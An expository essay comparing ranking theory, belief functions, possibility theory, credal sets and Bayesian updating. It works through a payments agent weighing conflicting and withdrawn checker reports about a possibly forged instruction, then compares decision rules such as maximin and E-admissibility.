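1. We can measure how strongly an agent disbelieves A by counting the independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to assert A before the agent stopped disbelieving it.
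2. An agent's beliefs should be consistent and closed under logic, and should stay so whatever evidence arrives.
3. They will do so if and only if its degrees of disbelief obey the rules for ranks and it updates by Spohn conditionalisation or a related rule.

Therefore an agent's degrees of disbelief should obey the rules for ranks.

The third premise is a theorem, and a small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent would need four sources to stop disbelieving A and five to stop disbelieving B, but only two to stop disbelieving "A or B". If three sources assert "A or B", the agent stops disbelieving it but still disbelieves both A and B, so its beliefs aren't closed. Now suppose that "A or B" would take five sources and A only two, and three sources assert A. They have in effect asserted "A or B" too, but three sources are too few to end the agent's disbelief in it. The agent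 then believes that neither A nor B is true, yet doesn't believe that A is false. Only the minimum rule prevents both failures.

For the first premise, Huber imagines standing on Sunset Boulevard and counting how many passers-by must tell him that Sacramento is the capital of California before he stops disbelieving it. In *Belief Revision II*, Huber (2013) acknowledges that real sources are usually neither independent nor minimally reliable. Some of the arithmetic also comes from this premise, which assumes that each source removes exactly one unit of disbelief.

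The second premise is more doubtful. Huber concedes that merely having beliefs that break the standard is probably not a defect, but thinks it is more likely to be one if the agent knows it has them. In the later *Ranking Theory*, Huber makes the argument depend on the agent's goals. An agent that wants only true beliefs, and as many of them as possible, has a reason to obey the rules for ranks. But some agents will accept a few false beliefs to gain many more true ones. In the lottery, the agent with a probability threshold has 999 true beliefs about individual tickets and one false one, while the agent with ranks has no beliefs about individual tickets. It is hard to see why the agent with ranks must be more rational.

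### Where the numbers come from

The consistency argument doesn't determine which ranks an agent should adopt. An agent that gives every world rank 0 satisfies the standard but believes only logical truths. Bayesians have the same problem with priors, but ranks are harder to check than probabilities. If a forecaster gives many events a probability of 90%, anyone can count how many of them happen, whereas a rank of 2 doesn't correspond to any particular frequency.

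Matthias Hild and Spohn proved that an agent's ranks can be measured from its contractions. Someone asks the agent to give up one belief and then another, and records what it still believes. If its behaviour fits the theory, enough of these trials determine all its ranks up to a constant factor. So a rank of 3 is three times a rank of 1 for the same agent, but the unit is arbitrary. Kern-Isberner and colleagues liken this to the problem of comparing different people's utilities. Two agents that both report a rank of 3 may disbelieve something to different degrees, so pooling their ranks is risky.

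Evidence doesn't come with a specified firmness either, and Sophia's conclusion depended on whether she updated on the forecast with firmness 5 or 1. Almeida and Casals complain that AGM offers little guidance on how to get entrenchment orderings from users, data or experts. Ranking theory makes this problem worse because it needs more than an ordering.

Designers of AI systems can derive some ranks from rules of thumb. Pearl's System Z gives worlds higher ranks for breaking more specific rules. From "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly", it gives rank 1 to a bird that can't fly and rank 2 to a penguin that can. If a program using these ranks learns only that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies, but if it learns that Tweety is a penguin, it concludes that Tweety doesn't fly.

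The amount of computation is also a familiar problem. Bayesian networks, which break up long lists of states, work for ranks too, but AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Small doubts that never add up

Suppose a machine works only if all of its 1,000 parts work. If each part independently has a 1% chance of failing, the probability that at least one fails is over 99.99%. If an agent instead assigns rank 1 to each part's failure, then by the minimum rule "some part fails" also has rank 1. The agent therefore believes that the machine will work, just as firmly as it believes that any single part will.

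The agent could instead give "some part fails" rank 0. But then at least one part's failure must have rank 0. If the parts are alike, every part's failure must have rank 0, so the agent can't believe that any particular part will work. A sensible engineer trusts each part and still expects some part to fail, but an agent with ranks can't do both.

Evidence about a single proposition does add up. Prakash Shenoy's version of Spohn's rule takes as input the strength of the evidence instead of the resulting firmness of belief, and two independent reports of strength 2 have a combined strength of 4. Doubt fails to add up only when it is spread over many alternatives. This seems the most serious weakness of ranking theory for an agent that makes long plans, because a plan with a thousand steps can fail at any of them. Such an agent would need probabilities as well as ranks. It would need them anyway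 to choose actions, because there is no agreed decision theory for ranks.

### Six experiments on disbelief

Kern-Isberner and colleagues noted that nobody had directly tested ranking theory on people's judgements of disbelief. *What I Disbelieve* (Go and Anderson, 2026) now reports six such tests with University of Waterloo students, who rated propositions from 0 (not surprising) to infinity (impossible).

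In the first two experiments, 168 people online and 63 in a laboratory judged questions such as which language a person from Quebec would speak if they spoke only one. In both groups, the median rank was 0 for French and 1 for English. For Urdu, it was 10 online and 7 in the laboratory. Go and Anderson conclude that ranks are reliable. Their evidence is mainly that different groups gave similar medians, which is weaker than showing that the same person gives the same ranks twice.

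The minimum rule predicted people's answers poorly. Online, the median rank was 5 for Spanish and 10 for Urdu, so the rule put "Spanish or Urdu" at around 5, but its median was 8. Only about 39% of the online answers to such questions equalled the lower of the student's two ranks, while about 35% equalled the higher one and the rest fell in between. Answers about temperatures in Boston came closer to the rule, but in general people seemed to average the two ranks.

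The third experiment asked 200 students about propositions and their negations. They rarely disbelieved both, as the theory requires, except when they imagined holding 900 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery. Many then expressed some disbelief in winning and some in losing. (Go and Anderson write that ranking theory resolves the lottery paradox by giving each ticket a high rank of disbelief. Under the minimum rule, however, the agent would then disbelieve that any ticket wins.)

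In the fourth experiment, 201 students played hide-and-seek against computer opponents that chose among three rooms with fixed probabilities. Go and Anderson report that the students' ranks matched the true probabilities better than their probability estimates did. This was true for the opponent that used all three rooms equally, where 56% to 58% of students gave matching ranks and only 31% to 34% gave matching probabilities. But a student could give matching ranks for that opponent just by writing the same number three times. Across all opponents, probability estimates correlated more strongly with the true probabilities (0.87) than ranks did (0.77).

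The last two experiments used Ellsberg's urn. Among 209 students who gave only ranks, 6.4% showed the paradoxical preference for known odds. Another 290 gave ranks and placed hypothetical bets. The pattern appeared in 49% of their first bets but only 8.6% of their rankings, and the bets barely correlated with the ranks. Go and Anderson suggest that the paradox comes from betting more than from belief. That may be right, but the students could give two colours equal ranks, whereas each bet forced them to choose. When Go and Anderson let them express indifference by splitting four bets between the options, the pattern almost disappeared from the bets too.

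### What people's mistakes can show

Ranking theory concerns how an agent ought to believe, so people who average don't refute it, just as people who make mistakes in arithmetic don't refute arithmetic. Averaging isn't evidence for probability either, because it breaks a rule that applies equally to ranks, probabilities, possibilities and belief functions. Anyone who fits the description "speaks only Spanish" also fits "speaks only Spanish or Urdu", so the second description can't be harder to believe than the first.

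The results weaken some of the theory's appeal, which comes from the thought that people naturally believe and disbelieve things in this way. Go and Anderson were partly motivated by the idea that evolution may have given people good methods, but if so, the minimum rule wasn't among the methods it gave them. The students may have graded surprise instead of disbelief, since the instructions treated the two as the same, and a person can be mildly surprised by something they never disbelieved.

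Given these experiments, developers who want an AI system to take its starting ranks from human experts should ask the experts about single cases and let the system calculate the ranks of the disjunctions.

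## One case under all five: no evidence, conflicting evidence, withdrawn evidence

Suppose an AI agent handles a company's payments, and an instruction arrives to send money to a new supplier. Either a manager authorised it (a), a manager sent it in error (m), or someone forged it (f). The agent starts with no evidence. It then gets two reports that disagree, and later learns that one came from a broken machine. At each stage it has to judge how strongly to believe f.

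### Before any evidence

A Bayesian with no other information can apply the principle of indifference. With three cases, f gets a probability of 1/3. But it is just as natural to start with two cases, genuine and forged, in which case f gets 1/2 and a and m share the other half. If the agent's designers list ten ways of forging an instruction and count each as a case alongside a and m, f gets 10/12. A longer list of forgery methods therefore makes the agent more suspicious of the same instruction.

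Dubois describes the uniform rule as Laplace's method of counting cases, which relies on the cases being symmetric. The faces of a die are symmetric, but the possible explanations of an instruction aren't. Averaging the answers from the two simplest divisions gives 5/12, but the agent would then have to decide which divisions to include and how to weight them, which is the original problem.

A better Bayesian reply is that agents are seldom this ignorant. If the company's records show that one instruction in a thousand is forged, the prior for f is 0.001 however anyone divides the cases. That works for payments, which companies record, but not for a kind of instruction that nobody has seen before.

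The other four formalisms can start from their vacuous states instead: every distribution over a, m and f, all the mass on "a, m or f", possibility 1 for each case, or rank 0 for each case. None of these states depends on how the cases are divided. If we split f into ten kinds of forgery, each with possibility 1, f still has possibility 1, because its possibility is the highest of the ten. If each kind has rank 0, f still has rank 0, because its rank is the lowest of the ten.

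The agent gets this advantage by having no opinion. Once it needs one, the result for f can again depend on how many cases are listed. If the agent gives each case a probability of at least 0.1, to avoid a vacuous credal set, f ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 with three cases and from 0.1 to 0.9 with two. The pignistic transformation, which Smets uses for betting, divides each mass equally among the answers in its set, so f again gets 1/3 with three cases and 1/2 with two.

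### Two checkers disagree

The agent now consults two machines. A signature checker, which has a 0.9 chance of working, reports "not forged". A pattern checker, which compares the instruction with earlier ones and has a 0.8 chance of working, reports "forged". A working checker is always right, a broken checker's report is unrelated to the truth, and the two break independently.

Dubois gives a standard way to represent such a source. If the source has a chance p of making its statement up, the statement gets a mass of 1 − p and the full list of answers gets p. Here is Dempster's rule applied to the two reports:

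| | Pattern checker working (0.8) | Pattern checker broken (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checker working (0.9) | Conflict, 0.72 | Not forged, 0.18 |
| Signature checker broken (0.1) | Forged, 0.08 | Any of the three, 0.02 |

Dropping the conflict leaves a mass of 0.28. Dividing by that gives "not forged" a mass of 0.643, f a mass of 0.286 and the full list 0.071. The belief in f is therefore 0.286 and its plausibility is 0.357. Neither source is certain, so the strange result in Zadeh's example of the two doctors doesn't occur here.

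A Bayesian also has to specify how a broken checker behaves. Suppose it gives each answer half the time. Then the signature checker reports "not forged" with probability 0.95 if the instruction is genuine and 0.05 if it is forged, so this report divides the odds of forgery by 19. The pattern checker reports "forged" with probability 0.9 if the instruction is forged and 0.1 if it is genuine, so this report multiplies the odds by 9. With a prior probability of forgery of 1/3, the odds go from 1/2 to 9/38, a probability of 0.19. With a prior of 1/2, they go from 1 to 9/19, a probability of 0.32.

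The Bayesian's answer also depends on what she assumes a broken checker reports. If a broken signature checker always reports "not forged", the Bayesian with a prior of 1/2 ends at 0.47 instead of 0.32. Dempster's rule uses only the two reliabilities, so its user doesn't have to guess how checkers fail, but a user who does know can't enter that knowledge directly.

Dempster's interval, 0.286 to 0.357, covers only the Bayesian answers that start from a prior between about 0.46 and 0.54. It leaves out other reasonable Bayesian answers, such as 0.19. If the agent knows that one instruction in a thousand is forged, it should enter that as a third mass function. Dempster's rule then gives f a probability of about 0.0005, as Bayesian updating does. An agent that left out the base rate would greatly overestimate the probability of forgery.

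A vacuous credal set stays at [0, 1] because it contains priors close enough to each extreme to outweigh both reports. If the agent starts with every probability of forgery from 0.1 to 0.9, it ends with [0.05, 0.81]. Dempster's rule gives a much narrower interval that lies inside both. *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating* gives the general result that, on uncertain evidence, Dempster-Shafer intervals lie inside those from Bayesian updating of a convex set and may be strictly narrower.

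In possibility theory, the signature report leaves the possibilities of a and m at 1 and lowers that of f to 0.1. The pattern report leaves f at 1 and lowers a and m to 0.2. Multiplying gives 0.2 for a and m and 0.1 for f, which rescale to 1 and 0.5. Dempster's rule gives plausibilities in the same two-to-one ratio, 0.714 for "not forged" and 0.357 for f. But the necessity of f is 0, whereas Dempster's rule gives forgery 0.286 support.

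For ranks, let the signature report count against forgery with strength 3 and the pattern report count for it with strength 2. These strengths are roughly the possibilities 0.1 and 0.2, read as powers of one half and rounded to whole ranks. Adding them gives f rank 3 and gives a and m rank 2. Subtracting 2 from all three ranks leaves f at 1 and the others at 0, so the agent believes "not forged" with firmness 1. This opinion is definite but weak, since one more report of strength 2 in favor of forgery would overturn it.

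### Taking a report back

An engineer now finds that the signature checker was broken when it made its report. The agent should believe what it would have believed from the pattern report alone. It may no longer have its earlier beliefs or the pattern report, but suppose it still has its current state and a note of how strong the withdrawn report was.

This is enough for a Bayesian agent to undo the update. The report divided the odds on forgery by 19, so the agent multiplies them by 19. The odds of 9/38 become 9/2, a probability of 0.82. With the other prior, the odds of 9/19 become 9, a probability of 0.9. With a credal set, the agent does the same for each member, so the interval from 0.05 to 0.81 becomes 0.5 to 0.99.

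Withdrawing evidence is just as easy with ranks. Shenoy (1991), in *On Spohn's Rule for Revision of Beliefs*, combines ranks by adding them world by world, and undoes a combination by subtracting. Subtracting 3 from the rank of f gives −2, and raising everything by 2 puts f at 0 and the other cases at 2. The agent now believes "forged" with firmness 2. Shenoy recommends subtraction because it retracts one inference without disturbing conclusions the agent reached in other ways.

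With possibilities, the agent divides the 0.5 for f by 0.1, which gives 5, and then scales all the values down so that the highest is 1. That leaves f at 1 and the others at 0.2.

Belief functions need one more idea. The commonality of a set is the total mass on sets that contain it. Dempster's rule multiplies commonalities and then rescales, so dividing them removes a report:

| Set | Commonality now | In the withdrawn report | Ratio | Rescaled |
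|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 0.357 | 0.1 | 3.57 | 1 |
| Not forged | 0.714 | 1 | 0.714 | 0.2 |
| Any of the three | 0.071 | 0.1 | 0.714 | 0.2 |

The last column belongs to a mass function with 0.8 on "forged" and 0.2 on the full list, which is exactly the pattern report.

All this works only if the agent has recorded how much the report changed its beliefs. Spohn's original rule takes as input only the resulting belief, such as "not forged" with firmness 3, so the latest report always overrides earlier ones. If the pattern checker reports last, the agent believes "forged" with firmness 2, and if the signature checker does, it believes "not forged" with firmness 3. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) points out this dependence on order. *Updating with Belief Functions, Ordinal Conditioning Functions and Possibility Measures* (2013) finds the same dependence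 in a result-based rule for belief functions, which here gives f a belief of 0.8 or 0.08 depending on which report comes last.

Results are also a poor basis for withdrawing evidence. Resetting the agent's firmness to 0, its value before the signature report, would erase the pattern report as well. Contraction has the same fault here because it gives up a belief rather than withdrawing the evidence for it. Giving up the belief "not forged" puts all three cases at rank 0, so the agent suspends judgement even though its remaining evidence supports forgery.

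### Updates that lose information

Suppose the agent had treated the signature checker as infallible and conditioned on "not forged". The probability of forgery would then have been 0 whether its prior was 1/3, 1/2 or 0.001, so when the engineer's news arrived, the agent could not have recovered that prior from its current state.

Assigning a mass of 1 to "not forged", a possibility of 0 to f, or an infinite rank to f has the same effect. In each of these formalisms, an agent can undo an update if the evidence had finite strength, but not if the agent treated it as certain.

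The minimum rule in possibility theory is an exception, because it loses information even when the evidence is weak. The signature report caps the possibility of f at 0.1, so that possibility becomes 0.1 whether it was 1 or 0.3 before. The agent can't recover the earlier value even if it knows the strength of the report.

Our case is even worse because the final state retains nothing from the pattern report. Taking the minimum across the two reports gives 0.2 for a and m and 0.1 for f. The ordinal rule then raises the highest values to 1 and leaves f at 0.1, which is the state the signature report would have produced alone. An agent that uses this rule has to store its reports and recombine the remaining ones whenever it withdraws one.

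### What a Bayesian can do about it

The simplest repair is Jeffrey conditioning. When experience changes the probability of E to some value p without making E certain, the agent sets

P′(A) = p × P(A | E) + (1 − p) × P(A | not E).

With a prior of 1/3, the signature report alone lowers f to 1/39, and the rule divides the other 38/39 equally between a and m, as before. No probability reaches zero, so the agent can reverse the update. But Jeffrey's p is a result and has the defects just described. The agent should therefore record the report's likelihoods, which are 0.95 if the instruction was genuine and 0.05 if it was forged. If it stores its prior and the likelihoods for every report, it can later remove the effect of any report. Since the 1970s, AI researchers have built programs that do something similar for beliefs without probabilities. These truth maintenance systems, which Almeida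 and Casals review, record the reasons for each belief so that they can retract it when those reasons fail.

Jonathan Weisberg found that Jeffrey's rule can fail to undo an update when the evidence for it is undermined. Suppose Sophia glances at a sock and her probability that it is red goes from 0.1 to 0.9. She then learns that the lighting makes every sock look red, so her probability should return to 0.1. But before she looked, she treated the lighting and the sock's colour as independent. Jeffrey's rule preserves that independence, so learning about the lighting leaves her probability at 0.9.

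Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, replies that Weisberg's description of the update leaves out Sophia's belief that her confidence came from looking. For all she believes, it could have come from clairvoyance, and then the lighting would be irrelevant. If her beliefs do connect the lighting with her change of mind, the rule gives the right answer. Huber thinks the same reply works for ranks and belief functions.

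For the payments agent, this means keeping track of the checker as well as the instruction. With a prior of 1/3, its probabilities after both reports are:

| | Not forged | Forged |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checker working | 0.766 | 0 |
| Signature checker broken | 0.043 | 0.191 |

When the engineer reports that the checker was broken, the agent conditions on the bottom row, and the probability of f becomes 0.191 / 0.234, or 0.82, as before. The agent doesn't need to undo anything, because the withdrawal is more evidence.

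This approach can do better than subtraction. Suppose forgers disable the signature checker half the time, while it is broken for only a tenth of genuine instructions. A broken checker is then a sign of forgery, and f should rise to 0.96. An agent that only deleted the report would raise f only to 0.82. However, this approach requires someone to foresee how a checker might fail. Stored likelihoods let the agent remove a report for a reason nobody foresaw, so a sensible design would use both methods.

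Other repairs are for agents that have already given something a probability of zero. A Popper function allows conditioning on events of probability zero, so an agent could give forgery probability 0 and still have opinions about what to expect if the instruction turned out to be forged. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change* (Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos, 2025) shows that, in closely related models, an agent that learns E keeps its probabilities conditional on events inside E, so it can handle further surprises there, but loses all its other conditional probabilities. An agent that has learned "not forged" therefore has no fallback if it later finds that this was wrong. According to Huber, Popper functions also have no straightforward version of Jeffrey's rule.

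Lexicographic probabilities form an ordered list of distributions. The agent uses the first one, and moves down the list only when the evidence has probability zero under those above. If forgery has positive probability only in the second distribution, no number of reports from fallible checkers will make the agent consider it, since a genuine instruction could always have produced them by bad luck. Ranks are more flexible. If forgery starts at rank 5, three independent reports of "forged", each of strength 2, are enough to make the agent believe it. Spohn's ranked probabilities repair the lexicographic approach by combining it with ranking theory, and Huber says they can handle any number of revisions.

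In most cases a Bayesian can avoid the problem by never assigning zero to anything that might be true. With a prior of 0.001, f rises to about 0.87 after four independent reports from machines like the pattern checker. So reversibility gives the rival formalisms very little advantage over a careful Bayesian who stores likelihoods. The rival formalisms do have a starting point that doesn't depend on how someone divided the cases. With belief functions, the designer also doesn't have to guess how broken machines answer, and ranks let an agent believe outright that an instruction is genuine while still being able to revise that belief.

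### Revising a set of acceptable bets

Imprecise probability developed separately from AGM, the standard theory of revising plain beliefs. Coussement and colleagues bring the two together by describing a belief state as a list of the bets an agent accepts and the bets it positively wants, called desirable gambles. Credal sets and plain beliefs both fit this description. For example, believing a proposition outright means valuing a ticket that pays 1 if the proposition is true as highly as a guaranteed payment of 1.

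After learning E, the agent ignores what a bet pays if E is false. It accepts a bet if, before learning E, it would have accepted the same bet with all stakes returned when E is false. For an agent with a single distribution that gives E a positive probability, this is ordinary conditioning.

Coussement and colleagues check this rule against translated versions of the AGM postulates. All but two of those they test hold in general. Roughly, the two that fail require an agent to keep all its beliefs when it learns something consistent with them. In a version of their counterexample, the payments agent will bet at even odds that an instruction is genuine, and has no other opinions. It then learns that the instruction came by email. This is consistent with its beliefs, so under AGM it should keep accepting the bet. But it accepted the bet for email and telephone instructions taken together, and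 for all it knows, every email is forged. After conditioning, it has no opinion about whether the instruction is genuine. The same happens if it learns that the instruction came by telephone, so this is a case of dilation.

One can respond by giving up either the two postulates or conditioning as a rule for revision. Giving up the postulates seems better, because the agent never had a belief about emails in particular. Both postulates still hold for plain logic and for full conditional probabilities, the models in which the agent has a probability given every possible event.

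The theory is less helpful when new information contradicts what the agent believes. If conditioning is impossible, the proposed rule discards every earlier opinion and keeps only the new information. Coussement and colleagues call this drastic and acknowledge that gentler rules are possible. A payments agent that lost all its beliefs whenever this happened would be of little use. Ranks work much better here because they determine which beliefs the agent falls back on.

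The counterpart of contraction is also more problematic in this general setting. *Conditioning and AGM-like belief change in the Desirability-Indifference framework* (Coussement, 2025) covers contraction in a narrower setting, along with a version of the Harper identity. Under the original identity, an agent gives up A by working out what it would believe after revising by not-A, then keeping only those of its current beliefs that it would still hold. The payments agent needed to remove the effect of one report among several, and giving up a belief in this way still doesn't do that.

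### The results side by side

Pairs of numbers are belief and plausibility for the mass function, and necessity and possibility for the possibility distribution. All of them concern f.

| | No evidence | Conflicting reports | Signature report withdrawn | Needed for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, prior 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.82 | Current state and strength of report |
| Bayes, prior 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.9 | Current state and strength of report |
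| Vacuous credal set | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | Nothing, since the interval never moved |
| Credal set from 0.1 to 0.9 | [0.1, 0.9] | [0.05, 0.81] | [0.5, 0.99] | Current state and strength of report |
| Belief functions | 0 and 1 | 0.286 and 0.357 | 0.8 and 1 | Current state and strength of report |
| Possibility, by product | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 1 | Current state and strength of report |
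| Possibility, by minimum | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 1 | All the other reports |
| Ranks | No belief either way | "Not forged", firmness 1 | "Forged", firmness 2 | Current state and strength of report |

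## Rules for choosing one action

An agent that puts the probability of forgery between 0.05 and 0.81 must still either pay the new supplier or hold the money. A Bayesian picks the option with the higher expected utility. An agent with a credal set gets a range of expected utilities for each option, and when the ranges overlap, it needs another rule. Several such rules exist, and some select acts that no Bayesian with a prior from the set would choose.

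### Ellsberg's choices

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices between bets on an urn like the earlier one, with 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones. A person chooses between the first two bets below, and then between the last two:

| Bet | Red drawn | Blue drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Blue | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Blue or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

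Many people bet on red in the first choice and on "blue or yellow" in the second. No single probability distribution makes both bets maximise expected utility. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring red to blue requires r > b, but preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. A different utility for money doesn't remove the contradiction, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

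Maximin does yield both choices. It picks the option with the highest lower expectation, which is the lowest expected value over the credal set. Here b, the probability of blue, ranges from 0 to 2/3. The bet on red has an expected value of $33.33 under every distribution in the set, while the expected value of the bet on blue could be as low as $0. "Blue or yellow" has an expected value of $66.67 throughout, while that of "red or yellow" could be as low as $33.33.

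These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the marble is yellow, so under the principle the yellow payoff should not affect the choice. But changing that payoff from $0 to $100 in both bets reverses the preference. Someone who uses maximin can reply that the yellow payoff does matter, because a bet that wins on both blue and yellow no longer depends on the unknown proportion.

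Ellsberg's choices also have a Bayesian explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people treat the odds as something the other side can rig. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often has an advantage. A Bayesian who suspects this can make the same choices, and an AI agent that deals with strangers might have good reason to suspect it.

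### Four rules that disagree

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main rules on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. Four of the acts in that example are enough to separate them:

| Act | Pays if heads | Pays if tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back heads | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
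| Back tails | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| Hedge | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| Take a fixed sum | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

- Maximin chooses the fixed sum, since 2.35 is the highest number in the "lowest" column.
- Hurwicz's rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. With equal weights it chooses the hedge, which scores 2.49. It chooses the fixed sum if the weight on the lowest value is above 5/6, and backs tails if that weight is below 1/7.
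- E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi defended, permits any act that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Backing tails is best if heads has a probability below 0.4, the hedge is best from 0.4 to 2/3, and backing heads is best above 2/3. The fixed sum is never best, because some other act is always worth at least 2.4.
- Maximality permits any act that no single alternative beats under every distribution. It permits all four. The fixed sum survives because each rival is worth less than 2.35 somewhere in the range.

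So maximin requires the one act that E-admissibility rules out. If one distribution in the set is correct and the agent doesn't know which, some other act is certainly better than the fixed sum, and the case against the fixed sum is strong. That case is weaker if the agent's belief is indefinite and no distribution in the set is the correct one.

E-admissibility and maximality permit both of Ellsberg's common choices, but they also permit the opposite ones. They often leave the agent with several options, which Jon Williamson thinks leads to paralysis. The usual reply is that a good rule should show when the evidence doesn't settle a choice. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. An agent that is indifferent between two bets will prefer one if a dollar is added to it, but an agent that can't compare the bets may still be unable to after the dollar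 is added.

That reply is reasonable, but a program has to output something, so it will need a second rule or a random choice, and its behaviour will depend on that too. Maximin usually avoids this problem by selecting a single act. However, Troffaes points out that it usually does so even under complete ignorance, whereas the permissive rules narrow the options as the agent's beliefs become more definite.

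### The axioms behind maximin

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maximin a foundation in 1989, much as Savage had done for expected utility. In their setting an act can lead to a lottery with known chances, so an agent can mix two acts, for example by tossing a fair coin to choose between them. They keep the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive, along with some technical conditions. The main differences from the Bayesian axioms are these:

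- Mixing two acts with the same third act must preserve the agent's preference between them only if the third act has the same outcome in every state. The Bayesian axiom demands this for any third act.
- If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

The urn illustrates the second axiom, uncertainty aversion. For a bet on blue or a bet on yellow, the lower probability of winning is 0. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets the agent gets, its chance of winning is b/2 + y/2, which is always 1/3 because b and y sum to 2/3. An agent that cares about the worst case therefore prefers the mixture to either bet.

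Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies their axioms exactly when it behaves as if it had a utility function and a closed convex set of probability distributions, and chose by maximin, picking the action whose minimum expected utility over the set is highest. The agent's preferences determine the set uniquely.

This makes maximin a systematic theory, but it doesn't show that a rational agent must be averse to uncertainty, because the axioms assume that aversion. The set also describes the agent's choices and need not match its evidence. An agent that knows only that b lies between 0 and 2/3 might still pay $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if blue is drawn. It then acts as if b were at least 0.2, and we can't tell from its choices whether it believes this about the urn or is being bold. The axioms also require complete preferences, though one of the main reasons for using credal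 sets was to let an agent have no preference between two options.

### Betting with belief functions

An agent with a mass function can apply any of these rules to the corresponding credal set. Smets's alternative is the pignistic transformation (from *pignus*, Latin for a stake), which splits each mass equally:

BetP(s) = Σ m(A) / |A| over every set A that contains s,

where |A| is the number of answers in A. For the patient with masses of 0.4 on meningitis, 0.3 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.1 on "concussion or tumour" and 0.2 on all three, meningitis gets 0.4 + 0.3/2 + 0.2/3, or about 0.62. The agent then maximises expected utility as a Bayesian would.

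Smets's main argument for this formula starts from a case where a fair coin will decide which of two mass functions an agent ends up with. He argues that the agent's betting probabilities before the toss should be the average of those it would have after heads and after tails. Only the pignistic transformation satisfies both this requirement and some symmetry conditions.

For Ellsberg's urn, the transformation gives each colour a probability of 1/3. Both of Ellsberg's choices become ties, so the agent bets as if it knew the urn held 30 marbles of each colour. The masses still differ between ignorance and balanced evidence, but that difference no longer affects the bet. As in the payments agent example, the result also depends on how someone divides the cases.

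The agent's prices also depend on whether it updates before or after converting its masses to probabilities. If it learns that the marble isn't yellow, Dempster conditioning moves the 2/3 on "blue or yellow" to blue, so the agent will pay up to $66.67 for a $100 ticket on blue. If it had converted its masses first and then conditioned, it would pay only $50. Smets requires the agent to update its masses and convert them only when it has to bet, which makes its prices after the news inconsistent with its prices before.

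### Possibilistic criteria

Dubois and Prade proposed two rules for possibility theory that need only an ordering. They put utilities u on the same scale from 0 to 1 as possibilities:

pessimistic value = the minimum over states of max(1 − π(s), u(s))

optimistic value = the maximum over states of min(π(s), u(s))

Under the pessimistic rule, a bad outcome lowers an act's value only to the extent that its state is possible. If every state has possibility 1, the value is the utility of the worst outcome. Under the optimistic rule, a good outcome can raise an act's value no higher than the possibility of its state.

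Suppose meningitis has possibility 1, concussion 0.6 and a tumour 0.3, and a doctor has three treatments:

| Treatment | Utility if meningitis | Utility if concussion | Utility if tumour | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Treatment A is never worse than B and is much better for meningitis, the condition with the highest possibility. But the pessimistic rule ranks them equally, because concussion determines the value of both. Treatment C is never worse than A and is far better for a tumour, yet neither rule ranks C above A. A Bayesian who gives all three conditions nonzero probability prefers C to A and A to B.

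An agent could repair this serious defect by comparing the next-worst cases whenever the worst cases tie. But Hélène Fargier and Régis Sabbadin showed that such refinements can take the form of expected utility with probabilities that fall very steeply from one state to the next, so the repaired possibilistic rules are close to Bayesian.

### Proposals for ranks

Phan Giang and Prakash Shenoy proposed a decision theory for ranks in 2000. *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory* (Spohn, 2017) illustrates it with an academic who has a secure job and is offered a more exciting one without tenure. The best outcome is getting tenure in the new job, and the worst is having to look for work in five years. The theory values everything else by comparing it with gambles between these two outcomes. For example, an outcome is worth 3 if it is as good as a gamble in which the academic believes with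 firmness 3 that the best outcome will happen.

Suppose the present job is worth 0. The academic should accept the offer if they believe they will get tenure, and decline if they believe they won't. Now suppose the present employer offers a chance of promotion. The value of staying becomes the smaller of two numbers: how much the promotion is worth and how firmly the academic believes it will come. If the promotion is worth 4, and the academic believes with firmness 5 that it will come and with firmness 3 that they would get tenure in the new job, they should stay. If the promotion is worth only 2, they should accept the offer.

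These verdicts sound sensible, but the theory takes minimums where expected utility takes sums. As a result, small doubts don't accumulate in the agent's choices, just as they don't in its beliefs.

Spohn concedes that the recommendations may look quite implausible in other examples. More broadly, he complains that researchers have barely developed these alternative decision theories beyond their axioms. Nobody has shown that the theories give sensible results in statistics or planning, and he sees no clear way to do game theory with them. Economists and engineers therefore have little reason to adopt one as a standard.

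### The least favourable prior

Bayesians have a strong reply to maximin. Suppose the agent in the coin example can randomise, and that it backs tails with probability 1/5 and hedges with probability 4/5. Its expected payment is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if the coin lands heads, and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 if it lands tails. Both are higher than the fixed sum of 2.35, so an agent following maximin will now choose this mixture.

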